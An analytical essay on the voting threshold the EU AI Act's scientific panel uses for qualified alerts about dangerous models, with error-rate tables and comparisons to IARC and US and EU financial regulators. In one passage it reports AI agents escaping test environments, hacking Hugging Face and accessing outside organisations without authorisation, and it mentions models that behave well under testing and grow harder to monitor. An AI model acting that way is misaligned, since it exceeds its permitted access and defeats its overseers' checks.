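# What voting threshold should an expert panel use to flag a dangerous AI model?

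## Who votes to flag an AI model, and the two errors a panel can make

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets a panel of outside scientists formally warn regulators that an AI model may be dangerous. The panel needs a voting rule for issuing these warnings. If only a few members have to agree, the panel will sometimes warn about a harmless model, but if nearly all must agree, it will sometimes fail to warn about a harmful one.

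The new panel's 60 members began two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The Commission says most members work at universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The members' fields range from cyber offence to the measurement of computing power, so most of the people voting on any one hazard will specialise in something else.

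### The rules for an alert

Under *Article 90*, as the European Commission publishes it, the panel may send the AI Office a warning, which the Act calls a "qualified alert". It may do so if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51, the Act's test for models "with systemic risk". *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a Future of Life Institute explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes two ways a model can meet that test. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The other is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the size of the training data and the number of registered users.

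The second ground is a matter of classification. In the simplest case it only requires arithmetic about computing power, and experts who have the figures would seldom disagree. The voting threshold matters much more for the first ground, which requires a judgment about danger.

"Reason to suspect" is a low bar. A member can think a model is probably safe and still vote for an alert in good conscience. But the wording governs only what each member has to decide. The quota, which is the number or share of votes an alert needs, is a separate matter.

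The quota comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Article 18 requires "at least a simple majority of the members", which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. The preamble justifies this by "the relevance and possible implications of a qualified alert for a provider" (the company that makes the model), which is a reason to worry about false alarms. The preamble also says the panel should be able to issue alerts effectively, but it doesn't justify the quota by any concern for the public.

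Requiring a majority of all members is stricter than requiring a majority of the votes cast, because a member who is too ill, busy or undecided to vote has the same effect as one who votes no. If only 45 of the 60 members vote, the 31 votes needed are 69% of those cast.

Two other quotas are lower than this one. Under Article 15, one third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise any request for documents or information from a provider. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member officials have put in charge of a task. The AI Office may refuse it, and if the Commission obtains the material, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see it. Under Article 7, three members are enough to ask for a public hearing with outside parties, though the chair decides whether to pass the request on. The number of votes required rises from 3 to 20 to 31 as the consequences for a company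 grow.

Members can start work on an alert at any time without waiting for the AI Office, but other articles make this less attractive. Article 9 provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, and a member who has not been appointed rapporteur cannot ask for a provider's data. A member who suspects a model on her own would therefore start unpaid, probably with little beyond public evidence, and would then have to persuade 30 colleagues.

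Article 19 gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert, with its facts and reasons, to decide whether to take any measures. The AI Office can pause this period by asking for more information. If it decides against taking measures, it closes the alert. Otherwise, it can demand information, evaluate the model, or request that the provider address the risk. Before doing any of these, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which gives the provider further duties. An alert does not by itself take a model off the market, and the panel can later correct or withdraw it.

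### From June to November 2026

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to oversee general-purpose models from August 2025 until its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

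When its powers took effect, the Commission used them without an alert. In late August it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Two incidents from the summer then drew closer attention. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research and the models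 were in testing. The same doubt would apply to an alert about a model that has not left the laboratory.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. The agenda covered the incidents, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Since then, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every time a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information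 on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office briefed members on enforcement in the morning. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

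The panel has issued no alert that the European Commission has made public, so there is no public record of the 31-vote quota being used. Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its standing page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions an alert. This is good but not conclusive evidence that there has been none, because Article 12 does not list alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish. The two summer incidents were the obvious occasion for an alert, but the AI Office was already asking about them by October. An alert is meant to prompt the AI Office to use its powers, so one would have added little.

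The panel's rules of procedure are not public either. Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation requires the panel to adopt rules that cover voting, by a simple majority of its members and in agreement with its secretariat, and to have them published on a Commission website. The panel's page has biographies, declarations of interest and the text of the members' confidentiality declaration, but no rules, and the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting does not mention them. By contrast, the neighbouring Advisory Forum, which represents industry, academia and civil society, adopted its rules on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Board, another neighbouring body, endorsed new rules two days later, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

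Without seeing the scientific panel's rules, an outsider cannot tell whether members would vote on an alert openly or in secret, whether they would vote before or after discussing it, or how the panel would treat members who do not answer.

### Misses and false alarms

Each model a panel reviews is either dangerous or safe, and the panel doesn't know which, so it can make two kinds of error. A *miss* (or "false negative") is a dangerous model that the panel fails to flag. A *false alarm* (or "false positive") is a safe model that the panel flags. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that the panel fails to flag, and the hit rate is the share that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of *safe* models that the panel flags, which is different from the share of flagged models that are safe.

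The gap between those last two figures depends on the base rate, the share of models before the panel that are dangerous. If dangerous models are rare, even a panel with a low false-alarm rate will issue many of its alerts about safe models, because it sees so many more safe models than dangerous ones.

A false alarm in this sense need not be anyone's fault. The law requires reason to suspect, and a panelist can have excellent reason to suspect a model that later proves harmless. Each panelist works from a *signal*, meaning her evidence about the model, such as a test result, a colleague's report, or her own attempts to make it misbehave. Signals can be misleading, because a dangerous model may behave well during a test and a safe one may produce alarming output that turns out not to indicate danger.

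False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. An alert sets off an inquiry, which has a fair chance of revealing that the alarm was false. A miss is discovered only if the model does harm or somebody else finds the problem. A panel's public record will therefore tend to make it look more overcautious than it is.

### A panel of nine

A small example shows how the quota trades one error against the other. Suppose each member of a nine-person panel flags a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. Given whether the model is dangerous, the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes one. Every member votes according to her own signal, and nobody abstains. Both probabilities are assumptions, since a panel with no known alerts has no track record from which to estimate them.

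If each member flags the model with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *j* of the nine do so:

P(*j* votes) = C(9, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *j*)

Here C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of nine. For a dangerous model and *j* = 5, the chance that five particular members flag it and the other four do not is 0.7^5 × 0.3^4, or about 0.00136. There are 126 ways to choose the five, so the chance of exactly five votes is 126 times as large, about 17.2%.

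Six, seven, eight or nine votes also meet a quota of five. Adding the chances of getting five through nine votes gives a hit rate of 90.1%, and so a miss rate of 9.9%. The same sum with *p* = 0.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. The table shows the results for every quota.

| Votes needed to flag | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 (any single member) | 0.002% | 86.6% |
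| 2 of 9 | 0.04% | 56.4% |
| 3 of 9 (one third) | 0.4% | 26.2% |
| 4 of 9 | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 5 of 9 (simple majority) | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 (two thirds) | 27.0% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 53.7% | 0.03% |
| 8 of 9 | 80.4% | 0.002% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 96.0% | 0.00005% |

One panelist deciding alone would miss 30% of dangerous models and flag 20% of safe ones. A panel that requires four, five or six votes to flag a model makes both errors less often. With any other quota, the panel does better than a lone expert on one error but worse on the other. A dangerous model gets 6.3 votes on average and a safe one 1.8, so a quota of seven requires more votes than a dangerous model usually gets, and the panel misses more than half of the dangerous models.

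Raising the threshold from five votes to six cuts false alarms from 2.0% to 0.3% but raises misses from 9.9% to 27.0%. Lowering it from five to four cuts misses to 2.5% but raises false alarms to 8.6%. The table alone can't settle whether either change is worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm each error does and on the base rate.

The example uses nine members, although the EU panel has 60, partly because nine is small enough to check by hand. Assuming independent votes would also make a panel of 60 look unrealistically accurate. With the same two probabilities and a quota of 31, it would miss fewer than one dangerous model in a thousand, and false alarms would be rarer still. Nobody should expect that of 60 real people who read the same papers and look at the same test results. The results depend heavily on the independence assumption even with nine members, and almost entirely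 on it with 60.

The example also shows how much the gap in the EU panel's published rules could affect error rates. Suppose two of the nine members do not respond. If the quota is a majority of all members, as in Article 18, five of the remaining seven must vote to flag, and the miss rate rises from 9.9% to 35.3%. If the quota is a majority of the votes cast, only four of the seven would need to vote to flag, for a miss rate of 12.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

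Article 8 raises a third possibility by calling for rules on voting "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. If silence counted as a yes, three yes votes from the seven members who answered would be enough, and the panel would miss 2.9% of dangerous models while flagging 14.8% of safe ones. Until the rules appear, it is unclear whether the panel could use this procedure for alerts, since Article 18 requires a majority of the members. With two of the nine members not answering, the miss rate ranges from about 3% to about 35% depending on how silence is treated, a larger difference than raising the quota from five votes to six would make.

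## The case for a simple majority

Before choosing a simple majority, the European Commission proposed a higher threshold. Its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024), which went out for public comment on 18 October 2024, required "at least a qualified majority" of the panel's members for an alert. In EU law, "qualified majority" usually describes votes in the Council, where 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, must agree. The term has no settled meaning for experts with one vote each, and the draft gives no figure. If it meant two thirds, an alert would have needed 40 votes out of 60.

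The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed changing "qualified" to "simple" in the draft sentence in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It called a qualified majority "an unnecessarily high bar", mainly because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Institute feared that the AI Office would miss evidence of danger because too few panel members agreed to send it. It also argued that a simple majority would be quicker, less prone to deadlock, and a better fit with the precautionary principle (that authorities may act on a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive).

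The final regulation of March 2025 requires a simple majority, as the Institute had asked. Its preamble does not explain the change, so it is unclear whether the Institute's request caused it. The Institute had also asked the Commission to publish alerts with the model's name removed and summaries of the AI Office's decisions on them, but the final text requires neither.

Four other groups that answered the consultation raised different concerns and didn't mention the quota, so none of them defended the higher one. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked for stricter rules on conflicts of interest and for deadlines on the AI Office's handling of the panel's requests. The final text sets deadlines, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reported that it loosened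 the conflict rules, requiring independence from providers of AI systems and general-purpose AI models instead of ruling out any conflict of interest. ACM, a professional society for computing, used its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) to question the limits on the panel's size and on the number of experts per country. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked what else the panel could do besides issue alerts. ACT | The App Association, the only trade association of the four, asked for experts who understand small businesses in its *Response to the EC consultation on the AI scientific panel* (2024).

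The Institute's weakest reason is the worry about deadlock, because a vote that falls short of the quota still produces a decision not to send an alert. However, supporters of an alert might take longer to find 40 votes than 31, and that delay could matter. The argument about missed evidence is stronger. In the nine-member example, a two-thirds quota misses nearly three times as many dangerous models as a simple majority does, and false alarms are rare under both. If a false alarm takes up only two weeks of officials' attention, it seems worth accepting more of them to catch more dangerous models.

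But the same argument would support a threshold below 31 votes. If alerts do little harm and missing a dangerous model is serious, it is hard to see why 20 votes shouldn't be enough, as they are for authorising a request for a company's documents. The Institute gave good reasons for thinking 40 votes too many, but it did not show that 31 is the right number.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for a simple majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same better-than-even chance of voting for the correct answer and that members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority of the group is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

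In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) prove this by adding members two at a time. The panel starts with an odd number of members, *n* = 2*m* + 1, each of whom is right with probability *p*. Two newcomers can change the result only if the original members were split by a single vote. They make a correct result wrong if the correct answer was one vote ahead and both newcomers are wrong, and they make a wrong result correct if it was one vote behind and both are right.

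Rescues are more common than spoiled results whenever *p* is above one half. Suppose *p* is 0.7. The correct answer is then 7/3 times as likely to be one vote ahead as one vote behind, which gives the newcomers more chances to do damage than to help. But they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong only 9% of the time, which more than makes up for it. Overall, rescues are 7/3 times as common as spoiled results. The net gain in accuracy from the two extra members is:

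C(*n*, *m*) × *p*^(*m* + 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*m* + 1) × (2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.7, going from seven members to nine raises the majority's accuracy from 87.4% to 90.1%, a gain of 35 × 0.21^4 × 0.4, or 2.7 percentage points.

Accuracy approaches 100% because, in a large group, the share of members who are right settles close to *p*. If *p* is above one half, a wrong majority becomes very unlikely. Shteingart and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong majority is at most 4*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

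Members of the example panel correctly judge 70% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, so the theorem applies to each kind separately. The table shows what happens as the panel grows while the quota stays at a simple majority of all members.

| Members | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
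| 15 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Under a simple majority, adding panel members reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models, which changing the threshold on a fixed panel cannot do. This improvement depends on members making independent errors, and it would be much smaller if they shared the same blind spots.

If *p* is below one half, however, the last term in the formula is negative, and each added pair of members makes the majority less accurate. This could happen even on a panel of able people. Suppose dangerous models tend to behave well in tests, and members vote to flag only when the evidence is strong, so that each member flags just 40% of dangerous models. A lone member would then miss 60% of them, and a panel of nine voting by majority would miss 73%. The AI Act's low standard, "reason to suspect", makes this less likely, because members can vote for an alert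 before they are convinced. But a member who thinks of an alert as an accusation may well apply a stricter standard than the law's.

### When a majority is the best rule

Condorcet's theorem compares a majority with a single member, and a larger panel with a smaller one, but not a majority with other quotas. Shteingart and colleagues also prove that if dangerous and safe models are equally common, and every member is equally likely to be right about either kind, no other way of using the votes produces fewer errors than a simple majority.

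The argument for a simple majority is that equally reliable votes on opposite sides cancel out. Suppose each member is right 75% of the time about both dangerous and safe models. A vote to flag is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by three, and a vote against divides them by three. If the odds start even and the panel votes five to four to flag, four votes on each side cancel and the remaining vote makes the odds three to one that the model is dangerous. If the panel votes five to four against flagging, the odds are three to one that it is safe. The side with more votes is therefore more likely to be right, however narrow its lead.

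Minimising the number of errors is a sensible goal only if missing a dangerous model is as harmful as flagging a safe one. The result therefore depends on four conditions besides independence: members are equally able, they make both errors equally often, dangerous and safe models are equally common, and both errors are equally harmful. A panel assessing AI models probably meets none of these four conditions.

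A panel's members will not be equally able to judge every hazard. Suppose one specialist is right 95% of the time and her eight colleagues are each right 60% of the time. Her vote shifts the odds by a factor of 19, and each of theirs by a factor of 1.5. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all eight colleagues disagree with her. Their combined votes then shift the odds by 1.5^8, or about 26, which outweighs her 19. If even one colleague sides with her, the net shift from the other votes is only 1.5^6, or about 11. Under majority rule, any five colleagues can outvote her.

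The EU panel's confidentiality rules make this problem worse. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see a provider's documents. If an alert rests on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who have not seen them. Those members would be voting largely on how far they trust three colleagues.

There is also no reason to expect members to make both errors equally often. In the nine-member example, they miss 30% of dangerous models and flag 20% of safe ones. A vote to flag therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2), while a vote against divides them by only about 2.7 (0.8 divided by 0.3). If half of all models are dangerous, four votes to flag and five against still leave danger slightly more likely than not, at about 1.1 to 1. If both errors are also equally harmful, a quota of four would get 5.5% of models wrong and a quota of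 five would get 5.9% wrong. A simple majority is therefore slightly worse than a quota of four, even in an example that otherwise favors it.

The remaining two conditions affect the quota in opposite ways. It should be higher if dangerous models are rare, but lower if missing one would do serious harm. Without estimates of both, nobody can tell whether a simple majority requires too many votes or too few.

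A regulator who cannot estimate the base rate or how bad each error would be could reasonably choose a quota near the middle, to avoid a high rate of either error. Of the nine possible quotas in the example, only four and five keep both error rates below 10%. A simple majority is also easy to explain, and it doesn't require the Commission to announce how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. The case for it is mostly practical, since Condorcet's mathematics supports one half only under conditions this panel is unlikely to meet.

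### How many votes the EU panel really needs

An alert needs 31 votes however few members take part, so the share of votes cast that it needs rises with every member who does not vote. If 14 or more do not vote, that share is over two thirds, which is something like the supermajority that the Commission dropped. If 30 do not vote, the panel cannot issue an alert.

Some members will not vote because they are busy. Article 11 should help by requiring members to respond to the chair and the secretariat, but it does not require an unsure member to take a side. A specialist in computing power may reasonably feel unqualified to judge a biological hazard and abstain. If the quota were a majority of the votes cast, her abstention would leave the decision to people who know more. Under the actual rule, it has the same effect as a vote against an alert. This matters most for narrow technical hazards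 that few members understand.

The silence procedure mentioned in Article 8 could reverse this default if members who did not reply counted as agreeing. The table shows how many of the members who answer would have to vote to flag, depending on how the panel treated the others. The middle column shows a majority of the votes cast, for comparison.

| Members who answer | Silence counts as no | Silence is ignored | Silence counts as yes |
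|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 (52%) | 31 (52%) |
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 26 (52%) | 21 (42%) |
| 45 | 31 (69%) | 23 (51%) | 16 (36%) |
| 40 | 31 (78%) | 21 (53%) | 11 (28%) |
| 35 | 31 (89%) | 18 (51%) | 6 (17%) |

If 45 members answered, an alert could pass with 16 votes in favour and 29 against, because the 15 silent members would bring the total in favour to 31. Calling that a majority decision would be odd, and a company subject to the alert would have good grounds to complain.

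Diplomats usually use a different silence procedure, in which a single objection stops the proposal. Silence makes agreement easier to record, but every participant has a veto. If the EU panel worked this way and had no fallback, its rule would be close to unanimity. In the nine-member example, all nine members would agree to flag a dangerous model only 4% of the time. The procedure would be much less risky if an objection sent the draft to an ordinary vote, because it would save time on undisputed alerts and keep the 31-vote quota for the rest.

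The panel has some freedom to settle these questions. Article 18 lets it add "more specific procedures" for alerts in its own rules, and the words "at least" before "a simple majority" seem to allow a higher threshold but not a lower one. However, the secretariat must agree to those rules, and the AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, therefore has a say in how hard they are to issue.

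### How the cancer agency decides

Since the early 1970s, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has run expert working groups that decide whether chemicals, viruses, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. The agency distinguishes a hazard, something capable of causing cancer, from a risk, the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. Its groups identify hazards and leave governments to decide what to do about them.

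Under the rules of IARC (2019), which the agency still lists as current, a working group "strives to achieve consensus", defined as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If consensus is not apparent, the chair may poll the members to find out how opinion is divided. The rules do not specify how large a majority counts as broad agreement, or what happens if the group does not reach it.

The groups have much more time to agree than a panel voting by email would. Members draft summaries of the published studies before they meet, then spend about eight days together. Subgroups of specialists assess the evidence from humans, animals and biological mechanisms, and each proposes a rating for its evidence. The full group revises those ratings, and then the chair proposes an overall classification. Experts with a conflict of interest may contribute knowledge but take no part in the evaluation.

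It is hard to find out how often a working group has gone ahead over the objections of a sizeable minority. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American advocacy group hostile to the agency, complains that deliberations are confidential and voting records undisclosed, and argues that this secrecy encourages groupthink and a bias towards caution. The agency says it withholds drafts because they would misrepresent a consensus that took a week to form. Without the records, outsiders cannot check either side's account of how the groups reach agreement.

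The agency's example only partly supports a simple majority for the EU panel. Like the Future of Life Institute, the agency assumes that experts can flag a hazard without deciding what regulators should do. But it asks for broad agreement, which sounds like more than 51%. The Washington Legal Foundation also argues that the agency's classifications have had far-reaching effects on lawsuits and regulation. If so, a finding with no legal force can still be expensive for a company, and the Commission's reference to the "possible implications" of an alert reflects this kind of worry. An alert would probably do less damage of this kind, because the agency publishes its classifications and the EU panel has no duty to publish its alerts.

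The agency can also do without a quota more easily because its groups can choose among several categories, including "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic. Members who disagree about whether a chemical definitely causes cancer may still agree to call it a probable cause. The EU panel can soften an alert's wording to win over doubters, but it must still either send the alert or not. If 30 members vote for it and 30 against, the AI Office receives nothing.

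## The case for a supermajority or unanimity

Under the present rule, 31 members of the EU panel can send an alert that their 29 colleagues think is a mistake. Someone who wants a higher quota could object that a mistaken alert may hurt a company and delay a useful product, and that officials who receive too many may stop paying attention. A narrow vote is also easy to dismiss as the work of one camp, and a low quota is easier for one camp to reach.

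### What a false alarm costs

An alert doesn't ban a model, but the inquiry that follows could be expensive. In July 2013, for example, a council of American financial regulators told MetLife, a large insurer, that it was considering supervising the company more strictly. Judge Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, counted 12 meetings between MetLife and the council's staff over the following year and more than 21,000 pages of submissions from the company, all before the council proposed a decision.

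An AI company under a similar inquiry might postpone a release until officials finished, leaving its customers without a product that was safe all along. News of the alert could also leak, because the AI Office must inform the member states' representatives before it acts.

In the nine-member example, raising the quota from five votes to six prevents few false alarms and lets many additional dangerous models through. That could be worthwhile if false alarms were very harmful, but most of the harm depends on what the AI Office does after an alert. Officials can close a weak alert within two weeks, or ask a few questions before they demand 21,000 pages. They can also weigh the cost to the company when they choose a measure. The harm to providers would be a much better argument for a high quota if the AI Office had to act on every alert.

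### Too many alerts to take seriously

Suppose five of every 100 models the nine-member panel reviews are dangerous. If four votes were enough for an alert, 63% of alerts would concern safe models. Requiring five votes would reduce that share to 29%, and requiring six would reduce it to 7%. An official who has seen most alerts turn out to be false will probably read the next one less carefully.

This matters even for the choice between five votes and six. With a quota of five, the panel would flag about 4.5 of the five dangerous models, compared with 3.6 for a quota of six. If false alarms led officials to neglect one genuine alert in five, the lower quota would lose its whole advantage. That much neglect seems plausible in a busy office.

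But the lower quota would still produce only about six alerts per 100 models, compared with four under the higher one, and six alerts are unlikely to wear anybody out. The EU panel, which has issued no known alerts so far, could also give the AI Office its vote counts, so that officials would know whether an alert had passed by 31 votes to 29 or by 55 to 5. With a quota of 40, officials would not receive the 31-vote alert.

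### A council that needs two thirds

The regulators who pursued MetLife belong to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the US Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. The council can "designate" a financial company that is not a bank, which puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules on matters such as capital. The legal test is whether the company's distress or activities "could pose a threat" to US financial stability, which is about as permissive as the AI Act's "reason to suspect".

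The voting rule is much stricter. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires votes in favour from at least two thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes. The council must reach this threshold once to propose a designation, before the company gets its hearing, and again to make it final. For most other decisions, the U.S. Code (2023) requires only a majority of the members then serving.

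The council has used this power on four companies.

| Company | Designated | Vote | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | Unanimous | Council lifted it in September 2017, by 6 to 3 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | 9 to 0 | Council lifted it in June 2016 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | 7 to 2 | Council lifted it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | 9 to 1 | Court struck it down in March 2016 |

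The first two votes come from the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013). Neither AIG nor GE Capital asked for a hearing to contest the decision. Prudential and MetLife did, and the council split on both.

The two members who opposed the Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision on Prudential explained why in dissents attached to its *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013). Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the housing finance regulator, argued that no large financial institution had more than a tiny part of its capital at stake in Prudential. He also feared that putting one insurer under different rules from its competitors could distort the market. Roy Woodall, the insurance expert, objected that the council had imagined millions of life insurance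 customers withdrawing their money at once, which had never happened on that scale. He also complained that the council's reasoning would make any company above a certain size a threat.

Woodall also voted against designating MetLife, according to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014). A state insurance commissioner who sat on the council without a vote opposed it too. In both disputed cases, the one voting member whose seat was reserved for knowledge of insurance was outvoted. The two-thirds quota did not make his colleagues defer to him. If he had seen a danger that they didn't, the quota would have made it harder for him to get a company designated, because he would have had to persuade six of them, including the chair, instead of any five.

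### Whether a broad vote is harder to dismiss

Nine of the council's ten voting members supported MetLife's designation, but it was the one that a court overturned. Judge Collyer found that the council had broken with its own published guidance in two ways without admitting it. The council had dropped the guidance's promise to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, and it had changed its definition of a threat to financial stability.

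The judge also objected that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. According to the law firm Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the court reasoned that regulators who ignore costs cannot know whether they are doing more harm than good. The cost would have been difficult to estimate anyway, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the specific rules that MetLife would have to follow. The government appealed, but MetLife finally won in January 2018.

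Neither objection concerned how many members had voted for the designation. A provider that wants to discredit an alert will look for flaws in its reasoning, and a larger majority won't fix them. But courts examine reasoning more closely than most readers do. A minister or journalist who has no time for the reasoning may well be more impressed by a vote of nine to one than by a vote of five to four.

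Broad support didn't make the AIG decision last either. The council unanimously designated the company a "systemically important financial institution" (SIFI), then reversed itself four years later under a new Treasury secretary. The heads of the bank deposit insurer, the consumer finance bureau and the housing finance regulator voted against the reversal, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI designation falls* (2017). Business Insurance's *Competitive impact, financial market stability debated in AIG SIFI designation* (2017) reported their view that distress at AIG could still threaten the financial system.

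Under the statute as CustomsMobile reproduces it, lifting a designation also takes the votes of two thirds of the serving members, including the chair. Six members voted to release AIG, while the head of the securities regulator had stepped aside from the case and did not vote. Six is two thirds of nine but not of ten, so the vote met the threshold only if the council left the absent member out of the count. The head of the securities regulator also took no part in Prudential's designation, where the seven votes in favor were exactly enough if she counted and one more than needed if she did not. The EU regulation avoids this ambiguity by requiring a majority of all members.

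### False alarms and misses in the council's record

None of the four designations survives, but they were not necessarily all false alarms. GE Capital sold much of its financial business after its designation, and the U.S. Treasury presented the company's release as proof that companies could leave by reducing their risk. If GE Capital did reduce its risk in response, the designation may have been correct and even useful. The MetLife judgment was about the council's reasoning and did not establish that the company was harmless. Braun (2021), in a law review survey of the four cases, attributes the release of MetLife and Prudential to the council's change of approach under the first Trump administration.

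A long period of good health would not prove a designation wrong either. The council's claim was about what would happen if the company got into trouble, so it goes untested while the company stays healthy. A panel's alert about an AI model also goes untested whenever the provider fixes the model afterwards, because nobody finds out what the original would have done.

Misses are harder still to identify. Financial Advisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, Dodd-Frank's Watchdog Is in Retreat* notes that the council labelled AIG, which had shrunk since the crisis, but neither Berkshire Hathaway nor BlackRock, the world's largest money manager. Either omission could have been a miss or a sound decision. According to Collyer, the council did its first two rounds of screening internally, without telling even the companies, so outsiders can't see whether a company ever had six supporters on the council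 and needed seven. All four recorded designations would have passed under either a simple majority or a two-thirds quota, but that may be because a chair would rarely call a vote he expected to lose.

The council has not designated any company since 2014. Its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the inspectors general who oversee the council's member agencies. The council explained that it had not selected any company to consider.

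In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would largely restore its 2019 approach, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reported. Under the proposal, the council would look first at risky activities across the industry and take more steps before it could designate a single company, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). A report of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

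The two-thirds quota may not be the reason the council went twelve years without a designation. The Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, can veto any designation, so a secretary who disliked them could have prevented them all under any quota. It is also possible that no company deserved to be designated. But the high quota didn't protect the council from the complaints that usually motivate one. Companies still said that it had singled them out unfairly, and its decisions still depended on who held office.

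A designation also has much greater consequences than an alert. It places a company under new rules, as the Commission's decision to classify an AI model as having systemic risk would. Even if two thirds were the right quota for designating insurers, it wouldn't follow that scientists need two thirds to ask officials to look at a model.

### A board with two quotas

The European Systemic Risk Board is a closer match, because it issues warnings and cannot impose rules. It monitors the EU's entire financial system, and most of its voting members are governors of national central banks. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), a simple majority of the voting members present can issue a warning, and the chair breaks ties. Making the warning public or recommending action takes two thirds of the votes cast. *Article 10 Voting modalities of the General Board* (2010), an entry in the legal database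 Better Regulation, shows no change to these thresholds since December 2010.

This arrangement sets the higher quota for public warnings, where a false alarm would do the most damage. A public warning about a country's banks could start a panic, whereas a confidential one takes up some of officials' time. Before publishing, the board must inform the EU's member states and the warning's recipients, who may publish a reply. Publishing can, however, put pressure on the recipients to act.

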